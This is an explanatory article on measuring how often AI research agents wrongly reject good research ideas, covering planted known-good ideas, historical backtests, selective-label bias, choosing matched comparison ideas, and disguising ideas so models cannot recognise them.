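# Testing whether AI research agents reject good ideas: planted ideas and historical backtests

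## What the tests measure and why ordinary monitoring does not

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, screens and tests research ideas with little human help. Most current agents run on large language models and do research in machine learning, where a computer can carry out the whole experiment. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, drafts a paper and reviews the draft. One of the system's papers scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

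Such an agent has many more ideas than it can test. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) treats an idea as a short structured text with a title, a hypothesis and an experiment plan. The agent chooses what to pursue from a set of candidate ideas, called the idea pool. Adding an idea to the pool is easy, but learning how good it is means turning it into working code, running the code and scoring the result, so an agent with a fixed budget has to choose which ideas to test. The DeepScientist system (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated about 5,000 ideas on three machine-learning problems, tested about 1,100, and ended with 21 that improved on the method it had started from.

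An agent may drop good ideas, and two tests can measure how often it makes these wrongful rejections. One hides ideas already known to be good among those the agent is judging. The other has the agent judge ideas as of a past date, before they succeeded.

### One idea on its way through the stages

Suppose an agent working on image recognition proposes skipping training images that the network already classifies with high confidence. The example is imaginary, but the screening stages the idea would go through come from real systems. A screening stage is any point at which the agent can drop an idea.

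The novelty check usually comes first. The agent searches a database of papers, and a language model decides whether any of them is too close to the proposal. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 17 systems, describes how the first version of The AI Scientist does this. The model gets up to ten rounds of search, with ten papers in each. The system discards the idea if the model calls it not novel or reaches no decision in ten rounds. This check could reject the picture-skipping idea because it looks similar to an older paper on giving difficult pictures extra weight.

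The agent ranks each surviving idea against the rest of the pool. In DeepScientist, a language model scores each idea from 0 to 100 on utility, quality and exploration value (roughly, how much a trial would teach about unexplored areas). The system adds the scores using fixed weights and runs an experiment on the idea with the highest total. An idea slightly below the top stays in the system's memory, but if the budget runs out before the system selects it, it goes untested without ever being explicitly rejected.

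A coding agent then implements the idea and runs a pilot experiment. The pilot can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. Experts who examined a sample of 300 failed DeepScientist trials found that about 60% had stopped early because of implementation errors. Only an idea that beats the baseline goes on to a full study, which includes more datasets, ablations (runs that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes) and a written paper.

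Losses compound across stages. If three stages in a row each keep 80% of the good ideas they receive, only 51% reach the full study.

Some systems leave almost no trace of a rejection. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes AI-Researcher, which writes five ideas, picks the most novel and drops the other four without storing a score. In *The Denario project* (2025), a critic agent comments on each idea, and a second agent then improves the idea or changes it completely. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that refines any idea resembling earlier work. A rejection can therefore look like a revision, so anyone counting rejections has to decide beforehand how much of an idea must survive for it to count as accepted.

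### Why a wrongful rejection stays hidden

If an agent accepts a bad idea, the experiment gives poor results and somebody can see the wasted computing time. A rejected idea gets no experiment, so nobody can see whether it was good. Ordinary monitoring tracks success rates, experiment logs and the scores of finished papers, all of which come from accepted ideas.

No one can know whether an idea is correct when the agent rejects it, because a hypothesis is a claim about something not yet known, as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out. A rating of the idea's novelty and plausibility has to be used instead. Reading the agent's reasons gives more detail about the rating but no independent evidence about the idea. It can still reveal suspicious cases, but it is slow. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) spent over a hundred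 hours on logs, in which they saw agents quickly drop directions that had impressed expert reviewers.

Statisticians call the general problem selective labels. A judge who decides on bail learns whether defendants reoffend only when they are released, and a bank learns whether people repay only when it lends to them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses Y* for the true outcome of a case and D for the decision, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The recorded outcome Y equals Y* when D = 1 and is missing when D = 0. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem since at least 1983. They call it verification bias, and it can make a diagnostic test look better or worse than it is when only selected patients go on to receive the definitive examination.

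Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a decision rule learned only from accepted cases ends up arbitrarily far from the correct one. Research agents face a similar risk, because several of them use the results of earlier experiments to rank new ideas. If an agent wrongly drops a whole line of work, it never obtains the result that would correct its ranking.

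The direct remedy is to test some of the rejected ideas anyway. Weng and colleagues did something close to this when they tested 100 randomly drawn ideas for each of their three problems, bypassing DeepScientist's selection. The success rate was "effectively zero", against roughly 1–3% for the ideas that the system selected. This is good evidence that the selection helps, but only weak evidence that it rejected no good ideas. If 1% of the ideas in the pool would succeed, 300 random draws would still all fail about one time in twenty, and 1% of the roughly 3,900 ideas that DeepScientist left untested is 39, nearly twice the number of successes it found. Testing all 5,000 ideas would have taken over 100,000 hours on GPUs, the processors that run such experiments, and the project used 20,000. Using ideas whose outcomes are already known avoids this computation.

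### Four outcomes and two rates

An idea is good or bad, and the agent accepts or rejects it. To fill in all four combinations, a tester needs two groups of ideas. A known-good idea is one whose success rests on evidence that the agent does not see. A comparison idea has a similar form and topic but is known to have failed or to contain a flaw. In an invented example, an agent judges 20 known-good ideas and 40 comparison ideas:

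| | Agent accepts | Agent rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-good ideas | 12 | 8 (wrongful rejections) | 20 |
| Comparison ideas | 6 (false acceptances) | 34 | 40 |

The miss rate is the share of known-good ideas that the agent rejects, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of comparison ideas that it accepts, 6 of 40, or 15%.

In daily use, a supervisor sees results only for the ideas the agent accepts. Here, 12 of the 18 accepted ideas succeeded, and the supervisor might be pleased with that 67% success rate. A second agent that accepts only three of the same 60 ideas, two good and one bad, also has a success rate of 67%, but its miss rate is 90%. A supervisor can't tell the two agents apart from the success rate of their accepted ideas.

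The miss rate should be reported with the false-acceptance rate, since an agent that accepts everything never misses a good idea. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 1,099 research proposals taken from conference submissions and asked whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. With a plain instruction, the models on average approved 74.0% of the proposals that reviewers had marked as weak and rejected 8.2% of the strong ones. With an instruction to reject by default unless a proposal was clearly strong, approval of weak proposals fell to 19.9%, but rejection of strong ones rose to 63.8%. One model, GPT-5.4, rejected every proposal under the second instruction. The models and proposals were the same in both runs, so a miss rate measured with one prompt may not hold for the same agent with another.

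A single accuracy figure hides the same difference. Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer in The AI Scientist with human reviewers, using conference decisions as the standard. On papers from after the model's training period, the automated reviewer rejected 17% of the papers the conference had accepted and passed 52% of those it had rejected. Human reviewers, judging a different set of papers, rejected 52% of the accepted papers and passed 17% of the rejected ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages a reviewer gets right in each group, was 66% for both.

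For novelty checks, Liu and colleagues measured something close to a miss rate. They had a language model generate ideas from published papers and kept those containing a contribution that later papers had established but no earlier paper in the collection had. Seven existing checks then judged 400 of these ideas and wrongly rejected between 0% and 98.5% of them. The check from the first version of The AI Scientist rejected 51.8%. The two checks that rejected none also let through most or all of 380 reworded copies of published papers, so their 0% is weak evidence of accuracy. CoI-Agent's check did well on both counts, rejecting 368 of the copies and only 3.8% of the later-realized ideas. In this audit, a "good" idea is only one that was new at the time and has since been partly realized, and a language model assigned the labels. Even so, nobody running one of these systems would have seen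 a 52% loss of such ideas in its ordinary output.

### The two tests

A planted idea is a known-good or comparison idea that a tester places in an agent's idea pool without telling the agent. Before adding it, the tester disguises it by rewriting it to remove results, names and other clues while keeping its substance. The agent then screens its pool as usual, and the tester records which planted ideas survive each stage. This test is appealing because the agent works under its normal conditions, with the planted ideas competing against its own.

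In a backtest, the agent judges past ideas using only what was known before a date the tester chooses. The tester presents ideas that people could have considered at the time and compares the agent's verdicts with what happened afterwards. The knowledge cutoff is the latest date that the model's knowledge, or the material it may consult, is supposed to cover. Investors have long tested trading strategies on old prices in this way. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) applied the method to science, with a cutoff at the end of 2020 and astronomy papers from the following years as the measure of success.

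Mao's protocol scores questions that a system invents, whereas both tests described here ask the agent to judge ideas it is given. *ForeSci* (2026), a benchmark that limits models to literature from before a cutoff, has one task closer to these tests, in which the model ranks candidate research directions. Giving the agent 20 ideas sets the denominator of the miss rate at 20. When the agent invents its own ideas, there is no clear denominator, because an agent has not rejected an idea it never thought of, and there is no natural list of all the good ideas it might have had.

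### What makes a test informative

A rejection counts as a mistake only if the idea was good, and later attention is not enough to establish that. Mao counts a question as engaged when later papers took it up in some form, a standard that 73% of randomly generated questions met. Two people who independently labelled what had become of a sample of questions also agreed little, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison ideas need the same care, because an experiment can fail even when the idea is good, as with the DeepScientist trials that ended in programming errors.

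The agent must also not know how the idea turned out. Contamination is knowledge of an idea or its outcome that reaches the agent through training data or search, and it can raise or lower the miss rate. An agent that recognizes a famous success may accept it from memory, which makes its judgement look better than it is. An agent that recognizes a published method may reject it as already done, and a novelty check is right to do so. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the check from the first AI Scientist rejected all 380 reworded papers when it could find the originals in its search. After the auditors removed the originals, it still rejected 91 of the same texts, and only those 91 rejections were errors. Tests therefore need to disguise the ideas, control what the agent can search, and include a recognition probe, a separate question that checks whether the model already knows where an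 idea comes from. A backtest also needs a model that was not trained on information from after the date the test simulates.

Even an idea that succeeded, and that the agent has never seen, may be a poor test item. The idea must be one that a competent judge could reasonably have called promising on the evidence shown. If the picture-skipping method had worked only because of an unforeseeable quirk in one dataset, a sensible researcher would have ranked it low, and an agent that did the same would have shown good judgement. A disguise can also make an idea unsuitable if it accidentally removes the preliminary result or the argument that made the idea attractive. Ho and colleagues faced a similar problem because their labels came from reviewers who had read complete papers, whereas the models saw proposals without results. They therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of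 the proposals from the same text that the models received. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts considered unsound, so the missing results did not explain the leniency. Testers of a research agent can likewise show specialists only the disguised text. If the specialists also reject an idea, the agent's rejection of it is not evidence of bad judgement.

These requirements conflict. An idea that succeeded ten years ago may have been replicated many times, so it probably appears throughout the training data of any large model. An idea that succeeded last month is much less likely to be in the training data, but it may not hold up. Rewriting an idea more heavily makes it harder to recognize but also removes more of the argument for it.

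## Choosing the known-good ideas and the failed ideas to set beside them

Both tests start from ideas whose outcomes the tester already knows. An idea's label records whether it succeeded or failed. Labels for known-good ideas can come from six sources, which differ in what they prove, how long the labels take to arrive, and how likely a language model is to know the idea already.

| Source of the label | What it proves | Delay | Does a model know the idea? |
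|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated experimental gain | The method beat a baseline for more than one team | Months to years | Often |
| Later wide use | Many people found the method worth adopting | Several years | Almost certainly |
| Prize | A committee thought highly of the work | Months for a best-paper award, about ten years for a test-of-time award | Almost certainly |
| Citations | Other researchers mentioned the work | Two years or more | More likely as citations grow |
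| Reviewers' scores | A few experts thought well of a plan or paper | Months | Sometimes |
| Unpublished laboratory result | The method worked in one laboratory | None once the experiment ends | Rarely |

A replicated gain is the most direct evidence that a machine-learning method was a good idea, because it measures whether the method did better, as proposed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) builds 1,585 test pairs from measured results. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, so that differences in setup between papers don't decide the winner. They are compared on at least three benchmarks (standard tasks with a score), and the idea that does better on most of them wins. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has more pairs, 11,488 from 724 public leaderboards,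 but leaderboard entries usually come from different teams, which may have tuned their methods to different degrees.

Even measured results need checking by hand. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract results from papers, and human checkers found wrong labels in 11% of the examples in their first round of cross-checking and 2.5% in the fourth. The most common mistake was treating higher scores as better on metrics where lower is better.

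A tester should treat the winner of a published comparison as known-good only if another team has reproduced the gain, because the winner is often the method the researchers were promoting. The loser may be an older method that was a success in its day, so a tester shouldn't use it as a failed idea just because a later method beat it.

The other public labels are less direct. People adopt a method partly because the code is convenient or a large company supports it. A best-paper committee decides before anyone has had time to build on the work. Citations measure attention, including criticism, and a low count can't identify a failed idea. *HindSight* (2026) scores generated ideas by the impact of later papers that match them. It gives zero to any idea that nobody pursued within 30 months, but warns that such an idea may still be good.

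Reviewers' scores are available quickly but predict results only modestly. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The best-scoring proposals were about twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to produce a paper in the most-cited 0.1%.

### How ratings changed once researchers carried out the ideas

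Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how reviewers' ratings of research ideas change after the ideas are carried out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. The researchers each spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper, and they could change experimental details but not the core method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10, using a form similar to the one used earlier to rate the ideas alone.

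| Average score | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures that both rounds used. The AI ideas also had lower final averages, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

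For a tester, the more important result is that the early scores predicted little about the later ones. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both samples are small, and with 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement between reviewers also pulls such correlations towards zero.

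The written reviews suggest that the scores moved because people reading only the idea often assumed the method would work and rated how exciting that would be. People reading the finished paper saw the actual gains, and they also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements. In six of the AI projects, the researchers also scaled back the plan, using automatic scoring instead of the proposed study with human participants. Leaving out those six didn't remove the difference between AI and human ideas.

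A high rating therefore shows how promising an untested idea looked, but it can't make the idea known-good. The study is a better source of comparison ideas than of known-good ones, since some of its ideas appealed to reviewers and then did badly after a competent attempt. It probably contains few known-good ideas, because both overall averages after execution were below 5, which the review form describes as marginally below the acceptance threshold of a major conference.

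### Famous, obscure and unpublished ideas

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training, is so well established that a model may recognize it under almost any description. A little-known method that one other team has reproduced is harder to recognize, but its known-good label is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose an agent rejects 30% of the good ideas it doesn't recognize. In a set of famous ideas, it recognizes half and accepts all of those, so the measured miss rate is 15%. In a set of obscure ideas, it recognizes none, but 10% of the supposedly good ideas are bad, and it rejects 85% of those, so the measured miss rate is 35.5%. With these invented numbers, recognition shifts the measured rate by 15 percentage points and labelling errors shift it by 5.5. A tester can also reduce labelling errors by rerunning experiments, but can't easily remove knowledge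 of a famous idea such as dropout from somebody else's model.

This favours obscure ideas backed by solid measurements. Good sources are workshop papers whose results another team reproduced, and components of larger systems whose individual contributions several papers have measured.

Unpublished results are better still because the model is unlikely to have seen them, the laboratory knows exactly how it ran the experiment, and its records include failures that nobody wrote up. Wen and colleagues used 35 unpublished ideas, which had taken researchers an average of 103.4 hours each to carry out. They paired each idea with its baseline and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. Their prediction system, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 that could search older papers, chose the winner in 63.6% of these pairs, compared with 77% of the published test pairs. Thirty-three pairs are too few to show whether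 the drop is real.

At 103 hours per idea, testing 120 ideas would take one person more than six years of full-time work. Many would fail, so a tester would need to start with far more to get 60 successes. In practice, the tested ideas have to come from laboratories that already have them. They also stop being useful once they are public, because newer models may have trained on them. Si and colleagues released all their data, and several participants turned their projects into papers, so both may now be in training data. An AI company that tests its model on its own unpublished results has to check that internal reports and code didn't enter the training data. A second person should also rerun each result, because only one laboratory has seen it.

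### Finding and matching the comparison ideas

Failed ideas are harder to find than successful ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that positive results make up more than 85% of the scientific literature. Laboratory records are the best source of failures, followed by published negative results. A tester can also take a sound proposal and add one serious flaw, such as letting test data into the training set, as Ho and colleagues did in one of their checks. The tester then knows for certain that the proposal is flawed, but an added flaw may be easier to spot than the weaknesses of real proposals.

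The tester also has to exclude failures caused by poor implementation. Si and colleagues had reviewers rate how faithfully each project followed the original idea and how good the code was. A tester can require minimum scores on both before calling an idea failed.

Each comparison idea should then resemble a known-good idea in four respects:

- **Topic.** Both ideas address the same problem in the same subfield. Otherwise an agent that simply likes a fashionable subfield could appear to have good judgement.
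- **Period.** Both date from the same quarter of a year, so that similar background knowledge and computing power were available.
- **Length.** Both follow the same template, and their word counts differ by no more than about 10%.
- **Ambition.** Someone who doesn't know the outcomes rates each idea from 1 (a small change to one component) to 5 (a new approach to the whole problem). The two ratings differ by at most one point.

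*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) shows that papers can be matched by field and time on a large scale. It uses 720,341 such pairs for training, with citations as the label. A stricter check uses 541 pairs in which both papers also involve the same faculty member, which largely removes the effect of a researcher's reputation.

If the tester also matches ideas on how promising they look, the agent has very little left to judge. Matching can also miss differences that nobody thought of, so the tester should look for them afterwards. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose ways in which winning ideas might differ from losing ones, such as being more specialized, and kept 289 that they could test. Their prediction system was right in 81.3% of cases where the difference pointed to the true winner and in 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. An agent whose accuracy falls by much more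 than this is probably relying on such differences. Wen and colleagues also added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, which had little effect on the system's accuracy.

### Promise at the time and later success

Sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra, began as a possible treatment for angina. A reviewer who doubted that it would help angina patients would have been right, even though the drug later succeeded. The tester needs to know how promising each idea was on the evidence of its time, so that the agent isn't penalized for rejecting ideas that succeeded by luck.

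Experts often can't tell which of two research ideas will work better. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs of ideas. The majority vote picked the winner in 48.9% of the pairs, which is about chance. The fine-tuned prediction system was right on 64.4% of the same pairs. Its lead is only seven pairs, but it suggests that the descriptions may contain useful evidence that the specialists missed, so an idea that experts overlook hasn't necessarily succeeded by luck.

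For this reason it helps to collect two separate judgements, one about promise and one about why the idea worked. The following procedure does that without letting the agent's verdict influence anyone:

1. An organiser who will not rate anything writes each idea in the common template and adds a page on what researchers knew when somebody first proposed it.
2. The organiser sends the known-good and comparison ideas to five raters in random order, without labels. The raters come from neighbouring subfields, where they are competent to judge but less likely to remember the outcome. They finish before the agent runs, so there is no verdict for them to learn.
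3. Each rater works alone and first states whether the idea is familiar. The rater then estimates the chance that it would beat the baseline, decides whether it deserves a pilot experiment at a stated cost, and marks the passage that most influenced the decision. The organiser replaces any rater who knows the outcome. Wen and colleagues similarly discarded three answers from people who had read both ideas.
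4. Two other specialists see the outcome but not the ratings. They compare the reason given in the proposal with the explanation that later experiments support, and record whether the idea worked for its stated reason, for a different reason, or for a reason still unknown.
5. The organiser locks both sets of judgements, runs the agent, and only then puts the results together.

Known-good ideas that no rater would have tried belong in a separate list that doesn't count toward the miss rate. Ideas that worked for a different reason than the one given belong there too, even if the raters liked them, because an agent could have rejected such an idea after correctly seeing that its argument was wrong.

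### Easy, medium and hard groups

The raters' votes also show how difficult each idea is to judge. With five raters, the groups could be:

| Group | Known-good idea | Comparison idea |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 or 5 raters would run a pilot | 0 or 1 would |
| Medium | 3 would | 2 would |
| Hard | 1 or 2 would | 3 or 4 would |

The test excludes failed ideas that all five raters would have tried and known-good ideas that none of them would have tried, because their outcomes weren't foreseeable from the proposals.

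The hard group matters because competent judges sometimes reject work that later has a large influence. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62. About ten years later, the researchers compared the citations of the 808 manuscripts that had been published in these or other journals. On the whole the journals had judged well, since manuscripts that editors rejected without outside review later got fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without outside review.

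This result is less striking than it looks. A statistician's blog post, *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, points out that the journals accepted only 6.2% of everything they received. If the most cited papers were just as likely to be accepted as the rest, there would be about a 40% chance that all 14 were rejected. That chance falls to about a third if the calculation uses only the 808 published papers, which include the 14. The study still shows that the journals rejected some highly cited work, which is all a hard group requires, but it doesn't show that journals are especially bad at recognizing important work.

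Only a minority of the papers that journals reject later succeed, so a tester can't treat a random sample of rejected papers as hard known-good ideas. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts later received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them. Each paper chosen needs evidence of success beyond citations, and its original reviews should show that someone doubted the work itself, because editors also reject good papers that don't suit their readers.

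Research grants are a closer comparison than manuscripts, because a research agent judges plans and manuscripts also contain results. In 2009, a US economic stimulus paid for NIH proposals that had scored too low for normal funding. Clancy describes a 2015 study by Park, Lee and Kim in which 4% of these proposals produced a paper in the top 5% by citations among papers from the grants, compared with 7% of normally funded proposals. The reviewers had ranked the two groups correctly, but the proposals they would have turned down still produced top papers at more than half the normal rate.

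*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) uses a dataset with a similar structure. It separates highly cited papers that reviewers recognized from those they missed, and adds papers that reviewers overrated. On this set, the better models appeared to match or slightly exceed human reviewers at finding the most cited 1% of papers, but the comparison favours the models because the dataset deliberately includes the reviewers' mistakes. For the same reason, a tester who wants to compare an agent with people should use a different panel from the one whose votes defined the groups.

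Any report should also list the hard group's results separately, since most of the raters rejected these known-good ideas too. The group still shows how much unconventional work the agent accepts.

### A sample specification for 120 ideas

The following set would suit an agent that works on training methods for language and image models.

| | 60 known-good ideas | 60 comparison ideas |
|---|---|---|
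| Unpublished laboratory results | 25 | 30 |
| Little-known published work | 35 gains that another team has reproduced | 15 negative results with working code |
| Sound proposals with one added flaw | None | 15 |
| Difficulty | 20 easy, 20 medium, 20 hard | 20 easy, 20 medium, 20 hard |
| Required evidence | Better than a well-tuned baseline on most of at least three benchmarks, in two separate runs | No gain in two faithful runs, or a flaw that two specialists confirm |

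Each known-good idea has a comparison idea that meets the four matching rules. The proposals with an added flaw are based on ideas outside the set, so the agent never sees both a sound and a flawed version of the same idea. All texts are 250 to 350 words long and give a hypothesis, a method and an experiment plan. The set contains no widely used methods.

The tester should begin with about 100 candidates of each kind, because some will turn out to be familiar to the raters, impossible to match or unforeseeable. Rating all 200 candidates five times would take about 150 hours at nine minutes per rating, the time specialists spent on each pair in the study by Wen and colleagues. If there aren't enough well-supported ideas to fill the hard group, the tester should leave it smaller rather than lower the standard of evidence. In a group of 20 known-good ideas, one wrong label can change the miss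 rate by five percentage points.

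## Disguising an idea and checking that the disguise holds

The 120 ideas in such a set would still contain clues to their origins and outcomes if the agent read them as their researchers wrote them. An abstract reports the result, a method's name identifies its paper, and an old benchmark suggests when the idea was proposed. An agent that notices any of these clues can judge the idea from memory or with hindsight.

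A model may recognize a paper even if it was published after the model's training data ended. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-4o-mini reviews papers, using ten articles published in *PNAS* after that date. Without internet access, the model could still name who wrote six of them, because preprints and press coverage had reached the training data earlier. The researchers altered the titles and abstracts, asked again, and checked that the model could no longer identify the authors. Testers need to rewrite and recheck a research idea in the same way, and also check that the rewriting hasn't removed what made the idea worth trying.

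### Rewriting an idea in five steps

Someone who knows that an idea succeeded may describe it more favorably without meaning to, so the rewriter should work from a sheet that lists the hypothesis, the method and the experiment plan but leaves out the outcome. Comparison ideas go through the same steps, because a paper about a negative result may explain the failure in its first paragraph.

The first step is to remove results and hindsight emphasis. Scores and claims of success are easy to find and delete. Hindsight also affects how much space each component gets, because a finished paper tends to dwell on the component that turned out to matter and say little about the others. The rewriter therefore gives each component roughly the space it had in the original plan. The rewriter keeps any pilot results the researchers had when they made that plan, because a reviewer at the time could have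 used them.

Praise and blame in the wording can change a verdict even when the technical content stays the same. Guo tested this in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (November 2026), a single-author preprint. Two versions of Claude Opus wrote critiques of the same 79 papers, and a third model rated the papers from the critiques alone. It gave accepting scores 35 percentage points less often when it read the newer version's critiques. Guo then had another model rewrite every critique, keeping each technical point but dropping words such as "significant" and "novel". The gap fell to 24 points, so wording probably accounted for about a third of it, although the rewriting may also have lost some substance. A disguise could follow the same rewriting instructions, which were to keep every distinct point, add none, and use at most 25 words for each.

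Next, the rewriter replaces the method's name and other coined terms with plain descriptions, and removes the names of researchers and laboratories. It should not invent new authors, because names affect the verdict. Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same manuscripts with and without invented authors at four real universities. Showing an author lowered the rate of recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate, and manuscripts attributed to the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field. Wen and colleagues found little effect when they added famous laboratories to their own system's input, so the size of the problem depends on the model. The rewriter then searches the web for distinctive phrases from the new text and changes any that lead back to the source.

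The third step removes date clues such as old datasets, model names and processors, because an agent working in 2026 could reasonably reject a proposal to improve a 2019 language model as out of date. The rewriter can describe that model by its size and type. Replacing it with a current model changes the claim, because the evidence for the idea comes from the old one. The rewriter should do this only if someone has reproduced the gain on a newer model. In a backtest, the tester tells the agent what date to assume, so clues that fit that date can stay.

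Then the rewriter restores the doubts and weaknesses that people could see when the experiment was proposed, because a finished paper answers objections that were still open then. The rewriter can find these in the original reviews, the laboratory's notes and the organiser's page on what researchers knew. Each known-good idea and its matched comparison idea should carry the same number of doubts, of similar seriousness.

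Adding doubts to an idea might make an agent more hostile to it, but the best available test found little effect. Guo deleted the statements of limitations from 21 papers and, as a control, deleted a similar amount of neutral background text from the same papers. Compared with the control, removing the limitations lowered the percentile that AI reviewers gave a paper by an average of 1.1 points for two GPT models and 1.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Both changes could be due to chance. The reviewers could weigh the limitations against the results in these complete papers, so doubts might hurt a bare proposal more.

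### Matching the agent's own style

The fifth step is to make the text look like one of the agent's own ideas. If a planted idea reads like a human abstract in a pool of machine-written proposals, the agent may notice that it came from elsewhere, or may prefer the style of the other proposals.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found such a preference by simulating a conference. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had a research agent write another 100 from the same keywords. An AI reviewer built on the model DeepSeek-R1 scored all 200 from 1 to 10.

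| | Human papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Share accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Higher score of the two on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

Human judges disagreed with this reviewer on the 15 pairs in which it gave the AI paper the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. The sample is small, and picking the most extreme pairs makes disagreement more likely. The agent had also predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, and tidy invented results could raise a paper's score regardless of its style.

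A second experiment better separates the effect of style from that of results. Li and colleagues had a language model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. This increase is nearly as large as the gap between human and AI papers in the first experiment. The AI papers had shorter sentences and paragraphs, longer words and less repetition than the human papers, and polishing moved the human papers towards most of these features.

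Li and colleagues also found that human papers tended to score lower when their abstracts had more negative words, such as words about bias or risk, while AI papers with more of these words scored higher. The AI papers kept a positive tone even on these topics. This is only a correlation, and it concerns subject and tone more than admitted limitations, so it doesn't contradict Guo's deletion test. It does suggest that restored doubts should be phrased the way the agent phrases doubts about its own ideas.

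To match the style of the agent's own ideas, the tester collects perhaps 50 of them and records their headings, length, sentence length and use of lists. If they average 120 words, the 250 to 350 words in the sample set are too many. The model that writes the agent's ideas can then rewrite each fact sheet in the same format, in a session separate from the test. Someone has to compare the output with the sheet, because a model that recognizes the idea might fill gaps from memory and restore details that the earlier steps removed.

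### Knowledge distillation under a light and a heavy disguise

Knowledge distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A large network that classifies pictures gives each possible class a probability. For example, it might give a handwritten 2 a small probability of being a 3 and a much smaller one of being a 4. From these probabilities the small network can learn something about which digits look alike, which it couldn't learn from the correct label, "2", alone.

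These small probabilities are often too close to zero to have much influence on training. The method therefore uses a number called the temperature, T, when it turns the network's raw scores z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With raw scores of 10, 5 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%. A temperature of 5 gives 65%, 24% and 11%, so the small network learns much more about the less likely classes. In the original experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a small one trained in the usual way made 146. The small network made 74 errors when it also learned to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20.

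A light disguise leaves out the errors, the digits and the words "distillation" and "temperature", and restores one doubt:

> Train a compact classifier to predict both the correct label for each example and the probabilities that a larger, already trained classifier assigns to all the classes. Before computing these probabilities, divide both classifiers' raw scores by a constant greater than 1, so that differences between unlikely classes count for more. The compact classifier may copy the larger one's mistakes. Compare the compact classifier with one of the same size trained on labels alone.

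A competent reader could run the experiment from this text, but a current language model would probably recognize the idea at once, because the same mechanism appears in many papers, courses and code libraries. The agent's verdict would then show little about how well the agent judges promising ideas that nobody has tried.

A heavy disguise removes the mechanism as well:

> The idea is to use information from one predictive system to guide the training of a second system that needs less computation. The guidance may help the second system perform better than it would alone. The experiment would compare the second system with and without the guidance.

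A model is less likely to connect this text with a particular paper, but it no longer contains the idea. It leaves out what information passes between the systems, why that should help, and how to make the small probabilities matter. Thousands of methods fit the description, including many that fail. An agent is right to reject it as too vague, so that rejection shouldn't count toward the miss rate.

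Moving distillation's mechanism to another field, such as ranking products in a shop, produces a new hypothesis, and the evidence from handwritten digits doesn't establish that it is good. Distillation probably can't be usefully disguised from a current model, because its substance makes it recognizable. A text can describe the mechanism of a little-known method completely without matching much that the model has learned.

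### Published articles under invented names

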